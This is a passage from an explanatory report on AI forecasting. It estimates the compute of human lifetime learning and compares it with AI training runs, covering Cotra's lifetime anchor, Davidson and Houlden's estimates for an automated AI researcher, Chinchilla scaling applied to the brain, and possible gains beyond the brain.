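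Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier criticised the model as overconfident. He pointed out that it treated algorithmic efficiency and the fall in computing prices as single values instead of distributions. With distributions, a sensitivity analysis might have shown how much the model's results depended on these two inputs.

The human total also has fixed inputs. For example, the calculation above counts no compute for idle synapses, and a forecaster who included them could raise the rate by two OOMs or more. That would change the total more than any choice about hours, but the table leaves it out. The variance shares, including the 93% figure, therefore cover only the uncertainties that the forecaster chose to include.

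An error in the lifetime total also affects arrival dates less than an error in a growth rate. Growing by 12 OOMs takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold a year. Moving the target by two OOMs changes the date by only about two years at the faster rate.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to quote 1e24 FLOP without a range. Forethought does this in what it describes as a rough research note, where a single figure fits the rest of the document. This misleads readers when someone else repeats the number as a known quantity. Readers who see "1e24" beside the compute of a training run, which developers can count to within a factor of about two, can't tell that the human figure could easily be a hundred times too high or too low.

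The limits of 1e21 and 1e27 FLOP mark the lowest and highest totals someone could defend. Some forecasters mistakenly treat them as a probability interval in which every OOM is equally likely. On the log-normal assumptions above, half of the probability lies between about 3e22 and 1.4e24 FLOP. The chance of a total below 1e21 is 3% or 4%, while the chance of one above 1e27 is only about 0.2%.

Forecasters who agree about the brain can still get different totals if they count different hours. If one multiplies 1e15 FLOP/s by every second up to age 32, the total is 1e24 FLOP. If another uses the same rate but counts only a third of the waking hours up to age 18, the total is 1.3e23, which is 0.9 OOMs lower. Combining the low figure from one with the high figure from the other would produce a range that reflects the choice of definition as much as uncertainty about people. Forecasters should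 state which hours they count along with the total, and count the same ones throughout.

The same round numbers appear in this literature with other meanings. *GATE* uses 1e24 FLOP a year as the compute needed to run AI on the hardest tasks, after raising Carlsmith's figure by 1 to 2 OOMs on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. Over 32 years, that is about 3e25 FLOP. Cotra uses 1e16 FLOP/s for the AI model she expects to be transformative, one OOM above her central figure for the brain. Her median of 1e27 FLOP for the lifetime anchor equals the top of the human range, but it is a requirement for training AI and includes the 3 OOMs she added to the human total. Using it as the human total would understate the gap between human learning and an AI training run by 3 OOMs.

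## Measuring the gap between AI training and human learning

To measure how far AI training lags behind human learning, a forecaster needs the total compute of a human lifetime of learning and the compute of a training run that produces an equally capable AI. Nobody has yet published the second figure. Cotra guessed in 2020 how many times more compute than a person such a run would need with that year's methods. Davidson and Houlden assumed in 2025 the size of the run a company would use to train ASARA, and subtracted the lifetime total from it.

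### Cotra's factor of 1,000

Cotra multiplied her distribution for the compute used in human learning, centred on 1e24 FLOP, by a second distribution for how much less efficient AI training would be. The second distribution has a median of 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs), a standard deviation of about 5 OOMs and a longer tail on the high side. If the lifetime anchor is the right guide, researchers have about a 50% chance of training transformative AI with at most 1,000 times the compute a person uses to learn. The spread is so wide that a median of 2 or 4 OOMs would have fitted her evidence about as well.

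Part of that evidence was that AI models already learned from far more data than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota, had 200 lifetimes of experience, and AlphaStar had 10,000. None of these systems was transformative, and Cotra did not expect larger ones to need much less data.

Cotra also drew on Christiano's brief comparison of human products with their natural counterparts. He found that human products tend to be 1 to 3 orders of magnitude worse in the energy they consume while working and 3 to 5 orders of magnitude worse in what they cost to make. Cotra thought that training a model was more like making a product than running one, so she expected a larger penalty for training than the one order of magnitude she had assumed for a model's running speed.

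These were her reasons for putting the requirement above 1e24. She had other reasons for doubting that it would be anywhere near 1e24, and the main one was how neural networks scale. In her main model, training compute is the model's FLOP/s multiplied by the seconds of experience it needs, and a model with more parameters needs more experience. A simplified version with one second of experience per parameter shows the conflict:

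- Model slightly larger than a brain: 1e16 FLOP/s × 3e14 seconds = 3e30 FLOP
- Much smaller model: 1e12 FLOP/s × 1e12 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

Cotra's full estimates for neural networks had medians between 1e31 and 1e38 FLOP, depending on how much experience a model needs before its performance can be judged. For the lifetime anchor to be right, transformative AI would have to run on about a thousandth of the brain's FLOP/s or less, or a large model would have to learn from far less data than the trends suggest. Cotra found the first unlikely because it would require AI designs much more efficient than the brain, and she knew of no plausible way to achieve the second quickly.

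The last doubt about the lifetime anchor was that companies could already afford training runs of this size and had not produced transformative AI. AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million to train. Cotra therefore ruled out any requirement below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP. She also reduced the probability of requirements between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, by less for the higher ones. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, compared with about 10% for the neural-network hypothesis that required the least compute and under 5% for the rest. She gave the lifetime anchor a 5% weight in her forecast.

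These doubts all concern the methods of 2020. They are reasons to expect a large gap between AI training and human learning, and forecasting how far software can improve requires asking whether different software could close that gap.

### Whether a brain-like algorithm would scale differently

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very unlike a deep neural network, and that people could understand this algorithm but haven't discovered it yet. He doesn't fully believe these assumptions. If they are true, trends measured on neural networks give no reason to think the brain's algorithm needs 100 lifetimes of data, since people need only one.

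Byrnes also objects that Cotra's penalty counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into computer operations, so his figure of 1e15 FLOP/s already included any loss from using a computer. Byrnes gives the example of a chip that performs 5 billion FLOP per joule. It would need 200 kilowatts to run at 1e15 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying by another 1,000 because human technology is usually worse than nature would give 200 megawatts, which makes no sense. His chip figure is far too low by current standards. Forethought's estimate for today's chips, about 1e13 FLOP per joule, would bring the power down to 100 watts, but his argument doesn't depend on the number.

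The objection is only partly right. Carlsmith's figure assumes the right software, and Cotra's penalty also allows for software worse than the brain's. That part of the penalty double counts only if developers have found the brain's algorithm, as Byrnes assumes they will.

Byrnes also argues that a mature version of the algorithm would need much less than 1e24 FLOP, just as a laptop multiplies two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Carlsmith's estimate already assumes something much simpler than a full simulation, so the savings would have to come from replacing whole circuits, such as the ones that produce rhythms in a crab's stomach. Any such savings belong in the allowance for improvement beyond the brain.

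Cotra and Byrnes could both be right about the gap. Neural networks may need several orders of magnitude more compute than people, as Cotra's trends suggest, and a different algorithm could remove that excess. But if only a fundamentally different algorithm can remove it, the gap is a poor guide to what steady improvement of current methods will achieve.

### How large training runs have become

When Cotra wrote, the largest training run was an OOM below her estimate of 1e24 FLOP for human lifetime learning. Several runs have since exceeded that estimate by more than two OOMs. The figures below are Epoch AI's estimates, except for the last column, which compares each one with Cotra's 1e24 FLOP.

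| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Epoch AI's confidence | OOMs above 1e24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | Low precision | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | High precision | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 | Low precision | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | Speculative | 2.2 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6e26 | High precision | 2.7 |

When a developer has published enough information, Epoch AI calculates training compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. For some other models, it estimates compute from test scores. When it checked this second method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or 0.3 OOMs, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the human total.

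xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model whose training compute Epoch AI estimated at more than 1e26 FLOP. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about 5e26 FLOP. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace someone would have passed 1e27 FLOP by about the end of 2025. Many developers keep their training compute secret, so the true record may well be higher.

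Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as Cotra's estimate of 1e24 FLOP for human learning, and the model can't replace a human researcher. If that estimate is right and the trained model does as much useful work per FLOP as a brain, xAI's training methods in 2025 were at least 2.7 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Other developers' methods may have been better. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, although it had more pretraining data than any other model. Some people in the field suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. Forecasters should therefore compare human learning with the most efficient training run that reaches a given ability, which need not be the largest.

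The same figures provide a rough check on Cotra's lifetime anchor. Cotra states the compute requirement in terms of 2020 software, so the compute used in a later training run has to be converted. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that algorithms become about 3 times more efficient each year. At that rate, five years of progress multiply effective compute by about 240, so Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP would be equivalent to 1.2e29 FLOP with 2020 software. Cotra's adjusted median for the lifetime anchor was only about 1e28 FLOP. Grok 4 did not have an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, but this is only weak evidence against the anchor because Cotra's distribution has a long upper tail.

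### Subtracting a lifetime from a future run

Davidson and Houlden estimate a gap of 4 orders of magnitude for a 1e28 FLOP training run, with a range of 2 to 6. Forethought's earlier note estimates 5 because it assumes a 1e29 FLOP run, which it calls "GPT-6". The name refers to a training run of that size, not to any model OpenAI releases as GPT-6.

Both calculations use the same human total, and changing it has a large effect:

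| Lifetime total in FLOP | Gap to a 1e28 run, in OOMs | Gap to a 1e29 run, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 1e21 | 7 | 8 |
| 1e24 | 4 | 5 |
| 1e27 | 1 | 2 |

ASARA's training would use as much compute as 10 million people do in growing up if the lowest estimate of human learning compute is right, and as much as ten people do if the highest is right.

This subtraction requires an estimate of the future run's size. Companies will probably be able to train a model with 1e28 FLOP soon. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4 in mid-2025, it would reach 1e28 FLOP in mid-2027 and 1e29 in late 2028. The supply of chips suggests a similar date for the 1e28 run. To perform 1e28 FLOP in 1e7 seconds, or about four months, a company needs 1e21 FLOP/s, which is about 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of their peak speed. The largest data centre had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in June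 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Three more doublings would bring it to 2.4 million in about March 2027.

Growth may slow after that. According to Epoch AI, about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 came from longer training runs, and developers may not be able to extend their runs much further. Losing that source of growth at the end of 2027 would delay a 1e29 FLOP run by only about five months.

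It is harder to say which of these runs will produce ASARA. Davidson and Houlden's 1e28 FLOP is a tenth of what they think the largest company could use for a training run by the end of the decade, but the resulting model might not be able to replace every researcher. The gap would be 3 OOMs if 1e27 FLOP were enough, and 6 if it took 1e30. In the 1e27 case, AI software would already have become more efficient by the time ASARA arrived, so there would be less left to gain afterwards.

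### Whether the AI and the person are equally capable

The subtraction is a fair comparison of training compute only if the AI and the human end up with the same abilities. ASARA matches a human researcher by definition, but it may also know a great deal that no researcher does. Suppose it also had expert knowledge of 100 other fields, each of which would take a person ten more years to learn. A person would then need about 1,030 years to match it, roughly 34 times as long as a normal education, and the gap would be 2.5 OOMs instead of 4.

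A developer who wants only an AI researcher does not need most of this knowledge and could try to leave it out of training. How much compute that would save is unknown, because training on law or medicine may also improve a model's general reasoning. A forecaster interested in AI research can therefore keep the gap of 4 OOMs, but it does not measure how much more efficiently a person would learn everything the model has learned.

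A forecaster could also underestimate the gap by treating a model as equal to an expert because of its scores on written tests. A model can beat most people on these tests and still be unable to manage a long project.

### Whether they do equal work per FLOP

Two models with the same abilities can need very different amounts of compute to run. To compare training alone, Davidson and Houlden assume that a FLOP is on average equally useful for AI research whether ASARA or a human expert's brain performs it. This assumption can be called runtime parity.

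They chose the assumption because it fits their definition of ASARA. They suppose that the company uses as much compute to run ASARA as it used to train it, which is 1e21 FLOP/s. The steps are:

- 1e21 FLOP/s ÷ 1e15 FLOP/s per brain = 1 million human equivalents
- 1 million ÷ 1,000 human researchers = 1,000 per researcher
- 30 copies × 30 times human speed = 900 per researcher, close to 1,000

The agreement makes the model consistent, but it isn't evidence that an AI will do as much per FLOP as a brain. According to Forethought's earlier note, an AI might do more or less per FLOP than a brain. Cotra expected less, since she assumed a transformative AI would run on 1e16 FLOP/s. At that rate the company could run only 100 human equivalents for each researcher, about a ninth of what ASARA requires.

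The shortfall can be converted very roughly into training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling training efficiency is about as useful as doubling the number of parallel copies twice, because better training produces more capable models as well as ones that need less compute. They based this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. An AI that needs ten times as much compute as a brain to do the same work is therefore behind by the equivalent of about half an OOM of training efficiency. With Cotra's figure, the total gap would be 4.5 OOMs. The conversion becomes less reliable over several OOMs, because the evidence comes from much smaller changes.

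### The brain rate enters twice

Both the lifetime total and the count of human equivalents use the estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain, so forecasters who change it in one have to change it in the other. In the table, the person's learning time stays at 1e9 seconds, the training run at 1e28 FLOP and the company's computing power at 1e21 FLOP/s.

| Brain rate in FLOP/s | Lifetime total in FLOP | Gap in OOMs | Human equivalents per researcher, with runtime parity |
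|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 6 | 100,000 |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | 2 | 10 |

If a forecaster lowers the brain rate to 1e13 and changes nothing else, the training gap grows from 4 OOMs to 6. If runtime parity still holds, the company has 100,000 human equivalents per researcher, over 100 times as many as in the definition of ASARA. The explosion would then start with a far more powerful workforce.

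The forecaster could keep ASARA as Davidson and Houlden define it, with 900 human equivalents per researcher. Each human equivalent would then use about 1e15 FLOP/s. If a brain does the same work with 1e13, the AI is 2 OOMs short of runtime parity, which by the conversion above widens the gap in training efficiency by about 1 OOM, to 7. If a brain uses 1e17, the AI does 100 times as much work per FLOP as a brain, and the gap shrinks from 2 OOMs to about 1.

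A forecaster could keep both parity and the definition by changing how many chips the company has, but the gap would then depend only on the assumed size of the workforce and length of the training run, not on how efficient AI training is. With a brain rate of 1e17 FLOP/s, the company would need 1e23 FLOP/s to run ASARA. Training ASARA on the same chips for the same four months would take 1e30 FLOP, and the gap would again be 4 OOMs. It would be 4 OOMs at any brain rate, because a million human equivalents training for 1e7 seconds always use 10,000 times as much compute as one person learning for 1e9 seconds.

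### How wide the range should be

Davidson and Houlden's range of 2 to 6 OOMs is close to what independent errors would produce. The 90% interval for the lifetime total has a half-width of 2.07 OOMs. If the size of ASARA's training run is uncertain by 1 OOM in either direction, the two combine as follows:

√(2.07² + 1²) = 2.3 OOMs

Around a central gap of 4 OOMs, this gives a range of 1.7 to 6.3 OOMs. For a 1e28 training run, lifetime totals of 1e21 and 1e27 give a wider range of 1 to 7 OOMs. Pairing the lowest total with a 1e29 run and the highest with a 1e27 run widens the range to 0 to 8 OOMs, which again overstates the uncertainty.

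The central estimate of the gap may need a small adjustment. Davidson and Houlden count the small share of time people spend studying as room for improvement beyond the brain, so the median lifetime total consistent with their accounting is 6e23 FLOP. The gap is then 4.2 OOMs, with a range of 1.9 to 6.5 if the half-width stays at 2.3 OOMs.

But this calculation assumes that the brain rate affects only the lifetime total. If ASARA keeps its definition, an error of 1 OOM in the brain rate changes the gap by about 1.5 OOMs, once the difference in runtime compute is included. The half-width for the brain rate grows from 2 to 3 OOMs, and the half-width for the gap from 2.3 to about 3.2. Including doubts about runtime parity therefore widens the range from 2 to 6 OOMs to roughly 1 to 7. The narrower range is reasonable if a forecaster assumes parity and says so.

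### If human learning took 1e27 FLOP

If a person's lifetime learning took 1e27 FLOP, the highest estimate, then training Grok 4 took about half as much compute as a person's learning, and training GPT-4 took only 2% as much. Neither model matches a human expert at everything, but on this assumption that would not show that their training was inefficient, since they might fall short simply because they were trained with less compute.

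Cotra's argument based on what companies could afford would also no longer be convincing. No company is known to have completed a training run of 1e27 FLOP, so it would be unsurprising if smaller runs had not produced human-level AI.

A total that high requires a brain rate of 1e18 FLOP/s, which looks doubtful given how little compute current models need to run. A simple network uses about two FLOP per parameter per token, so Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, needs about 8e11 FLOP per token. At five tokens a second, close to human reading speed, it uses 4e12 FLOP/s, or 1/250,000 of the assumed brain rate. Language is only part of what a brain does, and the model is weaker than an expert in many ways. Even so, the model would have to be remarkably efficient to write competent prose and code with such a small fraction of the brain's compute.

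Models would still need far more data than people, because Cotra's data comparisons don't depend on how fast the brain computes. GPT-3 would have read 100 lifetimes' worth of text whether a brain runs at 1e15 or 1e18 FLOP/s. At the higher rate, people would learn from less data than AI by doing much more computation for each second of experience. Software that copied this might let a developer train on much less data without using any less compute.

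The test will become more informative as training runs grow. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative invited forecasts on whether anyone would train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027 (*Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025). If developers publish runs well above that size and the models still can't do a human expert's work, AI training will be less efficient than human learning, even on the highest defensible total for human learning compute. This assumes that the models, while running, do at least as much useful work per FLOP as a brain.

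## Adding the room for improvement beyond the human brain

Software that learned as efficiently as a person could still improve. Davidson and Houlden list seven sources of further gain and guess how much each could multiply training efficiency.

| Source of gain | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| Low share of relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
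| Better data quality | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Physical constraints on brains | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Variation between people | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| All seven together | 7,300 to 9e13 | 3.9 to 14.0 |

The factors multiply, so their OOMs add. The low ends sum to 1 + (6 × 0.48) = 3.9 OOMs, and the high ends sum to 5 + 1 + 2.5 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 14 OOMs.

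Davidson and Houlden lower the top of this range from 14 to 10 because 14 seems extremely high to them and some of the gains may overlap. They chose 10 by judgement rather than calculation. Any overlap would also reduce the low end, but they leave that at 4.

Adding all the high ends overstates the spread, as it does for the lifetime total. If the seven ranges were independent 90% intervals, the combined interval would be 6.5 to 11.4 OOMs, centred on 8.9. This would justify lowering the top of the range, but also raising the bottom. The range of 4 to 10 is centred on 7, so it makes sense only if overlaps remove about 2 OOMs.

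Davidson got the figures by asking various people how learning could become more efficient than the brain's and how large they guessed each gain would be. Others then reviewed the results. After one reviewer said there might be further fundamental improvements, Davidson added better learning algorithms to the list to avoid an underestimate. He considers that item especially poorly grounded because it stands for every improvement nobody has thought of. Only the first item, too little data, has a detailed calculation, and it accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the combined interval.

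### Whether the brain has too little data

A neural network's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A network is undertrained if it has learned from too little data for its size, meaning that a smaller network trained on more data could do equally well with less compute.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models to find the best balance between model size and training data. The models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The researchers concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, and their recommended balance works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than Gopher, an earlier model that used the same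 compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

To apply this result to people, Davidson and Houlden treat each of the brain's 1e14 synapses as a parameter and each second of life as one data point. Thirty years of life provide 1e9 data points, or one for every 100,000 synapses. Getting 20 data points per synapse would take 63 million years.

The possible saving follows from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, from its number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

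loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss of an ideal predictor, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a limited model and limited data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. For the brain, this gives:

- Extra loss from limited size: 406.4 ÷ (1e14)^0.34 = 0.007
- Extra loss from limited data: 410.7 ÷ (1e9)^0.28 = 1.240
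- Total extra loss: 1.247
- Training compute: 6 × 1e14 × 1e9 = 6e23 FLOP

Almost all the extra loss comes from the shortage of data, so most of the synapses add very little. The cheapest network with the same total would divide it more evenly. Compute is lowest when 0.34 times the extra loss from size equals 0.28 times the extra loss from data, because moving compute from one to the other then brings no benefit:

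- Extra loss from limited size: 0.563, which requires 255 million parameters
- Extra loss from limited data: 0.684, which requires 8.4 billion tokens
- Training compute: 6 × 2.55e8 × 8.4e9 = 1.3e19 FLOP
- Saving: 6e23 ÷ 1.3e19 ≈ 47,000, or 4.7 OOMs

Davidson and Houlden first read a saving of more than 5 OOMs off a graph, then reported 4.5 OOMs using code that Tamay Besiroglu wrote for this calculation. The difference between 4.5 and 4.7 may come from rounding. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found more precise values for the formula's constants in the original paper's source files. They also found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and refitted the formula to data reconstructed from one of the paper's graphs.

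| Constants used | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Saving in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 255 million | 8.4 billion | 1.3e19 | 4.7 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, more precise | 348 million | 8.3 billion | 1.7e19 | 4.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted | 291 million | 7.0 billion | 1.2e19 | 4.7 |

The choice of constants makes little difference here. In all three cases, the learner that uses less compute has seven or eight times as much experience as a person, or 220 to 270 years, and a network about 300,000 to 400,000 times smaller than the brain. On this analysis, the brain is oversized by a larger factor than it is short of data.

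### Whether a second counts as one data point

If the calculation were right, a language model with 255 million parameters and 8.4 billion tokens of training data would be as capable as a person. GPT-3 has almost 700 times as many parameters and was trained on 36 times as many tokens, but it could not do an expert's job. So either it is badly wrong to treat a second of human learning as equivalent to one token, or the formula doesn't apply to brains.

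A second of experience can easily contain more than one token. A person reads about three tokens a second at the speed Cotra assumed, while also seeing, hearing and moving. But much of this information is repetitive. Someone who sits in the same room for an hour doesn't get 3,600 independent views of it. The brain's learning algorithm may also extract more from each piece of information than a language model's does.

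The table shows how much depends on this. The first column gives the assumed number of tokens a language model needs to learn as much as a person learns in one second. The next three columns describe a language model with the same predicted loss as the person. The last column compares the brain with a learner that uses the same algorithm but has the best balance of size and experience. The calculations use the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

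| Tokens' worth of learning per second | Parameters of the equivalent model | Its training tokens | Its training FLOP | Saving from better balance, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 billion | 7 billion | 1.2e19 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 billion | 69 billion | 1.3e21 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 34 billion | 650 billion | 1.3e23 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 340 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.2e25 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 3 trillion | 46 trillion | 8e26 | 0.9 |

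For example, if a second is worth 1,000 tokens, the balanced learner would have 340 billion parameters and need 5.8 billion seconds of experience. Its training would take 6 × 3.4e11 × 5.8e9 = 1.2e22 FLOP, which is 50 times (1.7 OOMs) less than the brain's 6e23. Making each second worth ten times as many tokens narrows this gap by about one OOM.

A large saving is also hard to reconcile with the gap between AI training and human learning. If each second of human learning were worth one token, a language model could match a person with about 1e19 FLOP, and there would be no gap to close. But Davidson and Houlden assume that AI needs 1e28 FLOP to match an expert. For the formula to give that result, a second would have to be worth about 45,000 tokens, and better balance would then save only 0.4 OOMs, which is below their lowest figure of 1 OOM. So a forecaster who uses this formula can't add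 4 or 5 OOMs for too little data to a gap of 4 OOMs.

The calculation can't settle the matter because it applies the formula far outside the conditions in which researchers tested it. The brain has about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest model Hoffmann and colleagues used, and its 1e9 data points are a fifth of their smallest dataset. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the compute gap between the known and predicted models grows.

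According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), a formula for planning large training runs must be able to predict them from smaller ones.

The brain's low ratio of data to parameters is another problem. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly only for five models, all trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and the brain's ratio is 40,000 times lower than that. Some of the five had losses up to 70% higher than models trained with similar compute, and it is unclear why.

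The best ratio may also be different for lived experience. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio stays nearly constant for language models because the two exponents in the formula happen to be almost equal. Nobody knows whether they are almost equal for brains too. The ratio varies even among collections of web text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that the best model for Gopher's compute budget has 40 billion parameters according to one dataset and method and 73 billion according to another.

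A ratio of 20 also doesn't suit every purpose. It is best only for minimising loss with a fixed training budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train small models on much more data to make them cheaper to run. An animal has to become competent early in a short life, so a large brain that learns quickly from little experience may be a good design even if it wastes compute. AI developers don't face that limit, because many copies of a model can gather experience at once. A better balance would therefore plausibly save some compute, but the 4.5 OOM figure is not good evidence of how much.

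### The other six sources

The low share of relevant data reflects how people spend their time. Davidson and Houlden expect that improving the relevant data would bring a further gain, because people learn much faster from an outstanding communicator who has carefully organised the material. AI could prepare even better material, including demonstrations of work beyond any human's ability. They estimate, without a calculation, that this gain is at least a factor of 3 and plausibly 300.

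Physical constraints limit which algorithms a brain can use. Its signals travel slowly between distant regions, and each synapse changes based on nearby activity. A computer can adjust every parameter in response to an error in the final output. It can also use the same parameters in several parts of a network, which is essential to transformers, the networks behind current language models. However, computers have other constraints, such as the time needed to fetch numbers from memory. Evolution also developed the brain's hardware and software together, whereas a software intelligence explosion has to use existing chips.

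The factor for variation between people is based on the assumption that combining the best human mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, could raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that doubling the compute in human learning adds 30 IQ points. A gain of 100 points would then be equivalent to 3.3 doublings, or 10 times as much compute. This extends a relationship found among ordinary people well beyond the range where anyone can check it.

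Learning algorithms better than the brain's are possible partly because evolution does not always find the best solution. For example, one nerve in a giraffe runs down the neck and back up to end close to where it started. The genome also limits how complicated the brain's algorithm can be. AI could write a much longer algorithm, or put knowledge directly into a program instead of learning it.

Unlike the other items, coordination concerns teams. People have to put their thoughts into words, but copies of an AI could exchange their internal states directly. This could make a large group far more productive without reducing the compute needed to train any of its members. A forecaster who already counts better coordination as a gain in AI labour productivity should not count it again as a gain in training efficiency.

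### Counting the same gain twice

A forecaster can either remove irrelevant hours from the lifetime total or count them as room for improvement beyond the brain, but not both. Suppose that a tenth of a person's hours are relevant and ASARA's training takes 1e28 FLOP:

| Treatment of irrelevant hours | Lifetime total in FLOP | Gap in OOMs | Further gain from relevance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
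| Count them as room for improvement | 1e24 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Remove them from the total | 1e23 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Do both, by mistake | 1e23 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The mistake adds an OOM of headroom that doesn't exist. Someone who has removed the irrelevant hours should use only the other six items, which add up to 3.4 to 13 OOMs before any cut.

The same mistake is harder to spot in the calculation of how undertrained the brain is. If only a tenth of a person's seconds are relevant, a forecaster might enter 1e8 data points instead of 1e9 while still counting all the brain's compute. The saving would then rise from 4.7 to 6.7 OOMs, which already includes the factor of 10 for relevance.

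Other items overlap in ways that are harder to measure. Learning rules that adjust the whole network at once could count as freedom from physical constraints or as a better algorithm. Some people may learn faster because their brains have better algorithms, so the gain from human variation could include part of the gain from better algorithms. Better teaching material might make each second of experience worth more tokens, which would reduce the gain from correcting the brain's shortage of data.

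### Whether evolution has already found the best methods

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay disputing Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI could become vastly more intelligent within hours or days, argues that software is unlikely to improve by many orders of magnitude. Evolution has tested brain designs for hundreds of millions of years and found similar solutions in distantly related animals. AI researchers then arrived at much the same one, neural networks that learn to predict the world. If a far better general method existed, one of these searches would probably have found it.

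The essay compares this to video games. Each new console allowed better games, but programmers needed only a few years to get nearly everything out of its hardware, and no programmer is likely to make a 1970s Atari run a modern game engine. The essay also notes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, became better than people at Go by playing far more games than any person could in a lifetime, and showed no advantage over the brain in how much it learned from each game.

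These are good reasons to doubt large gains from better algorithms, but the argument is weaker against gains from better data. Evolution could not give a child a perfect teacher or let it study all night. Physical constraints, human variation, better algorithms and coordination account for 1.9 to 5.5 OOMs of the total, while the three items about data account for 2.0 to 8.5 OOMs. Someone persuaded by the essay could drop most of the first group and still expect improvement beyond the brain. The essay also argues specifically against *sudden* improvement, and concedes that the brain may not be perfectly optimised for intelligence.

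### Objections to the range

When Davidson presented the estimate online, one reader asked why better learning algorithms should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or 3 million, and why better data couldn't be worth a factor of several thousand. Known physical limits barely constrain either figure, and the reader found no argument in the paper that ruled out larger ones.

Davidson largely accepted this. He agreed that he had probably understated the uncertainty and that the range should be much wider, with more probability on very large intelligence explosions. He still thought the list was informative, because asking people for possible improvements had turned up several that could be large, when it might have turned up nothing significant. That is some evidence that the brain is not close to the limits, but little evidence of how far away they are.

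Another reader pointed out that the seven high figures add up to 14 OOMs, not 12 as Davidson had originally written. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the limit of 10. The reader also doubted that 14 was absurdly high for the limits of arbitrarily advanced technology, since the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005.

Davidson replied that transistors had started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas this estimate starts from the brain. For comparison, he calculated how far computers could surpass the brain in energy efficiency:

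- Brain: 1e15 FLOP/s ÷ 20 watts = 5e13 FLOP per joule
- Approximate limit for ordinary computing: 3e19 FLOP per joule
- Room above the brain: about 6 OOMs

This makes 14 OOMs look high, but energy efficiency and training efficiency are different quantities, so a limit on one doesn't imply a limit on the other. Davidson said 16 OOMs would be a reasonable upper limit, although it seemed too high to him.

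Readers also complained that the paper's equations and simulations made its conclusions look better supported than they were. One thought that most people would see only the headline forecast and overestimate the evidence behind it, and another pointed out that a result can't be more accurate than its least accurate input. Davidson answered that the model was only a few lines long, and that writing it down let others see what his guesses implied and substitute their own. But he added warnings to the paper, which now says that its estimate of the distance to the limits involves "a fair amount of guesswork".

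Writing out the seven items makes it possible to find errors, such as the wrong sum and the double counting, that a single overall guess would have hidden. But the range of 4 to 10 OOMs is not a meaningful 90% interval, because nobody has tested whether people can guess quantities like these accurately.

### More capability or less compute

Better software can reduce the compute needed for a given ability, or it can produce more ability from the same compute. Davidson and Houlden call the first a "downwards" improvement and the second an "upwards" one. Their estimate of the limits covers only upwards improvement.

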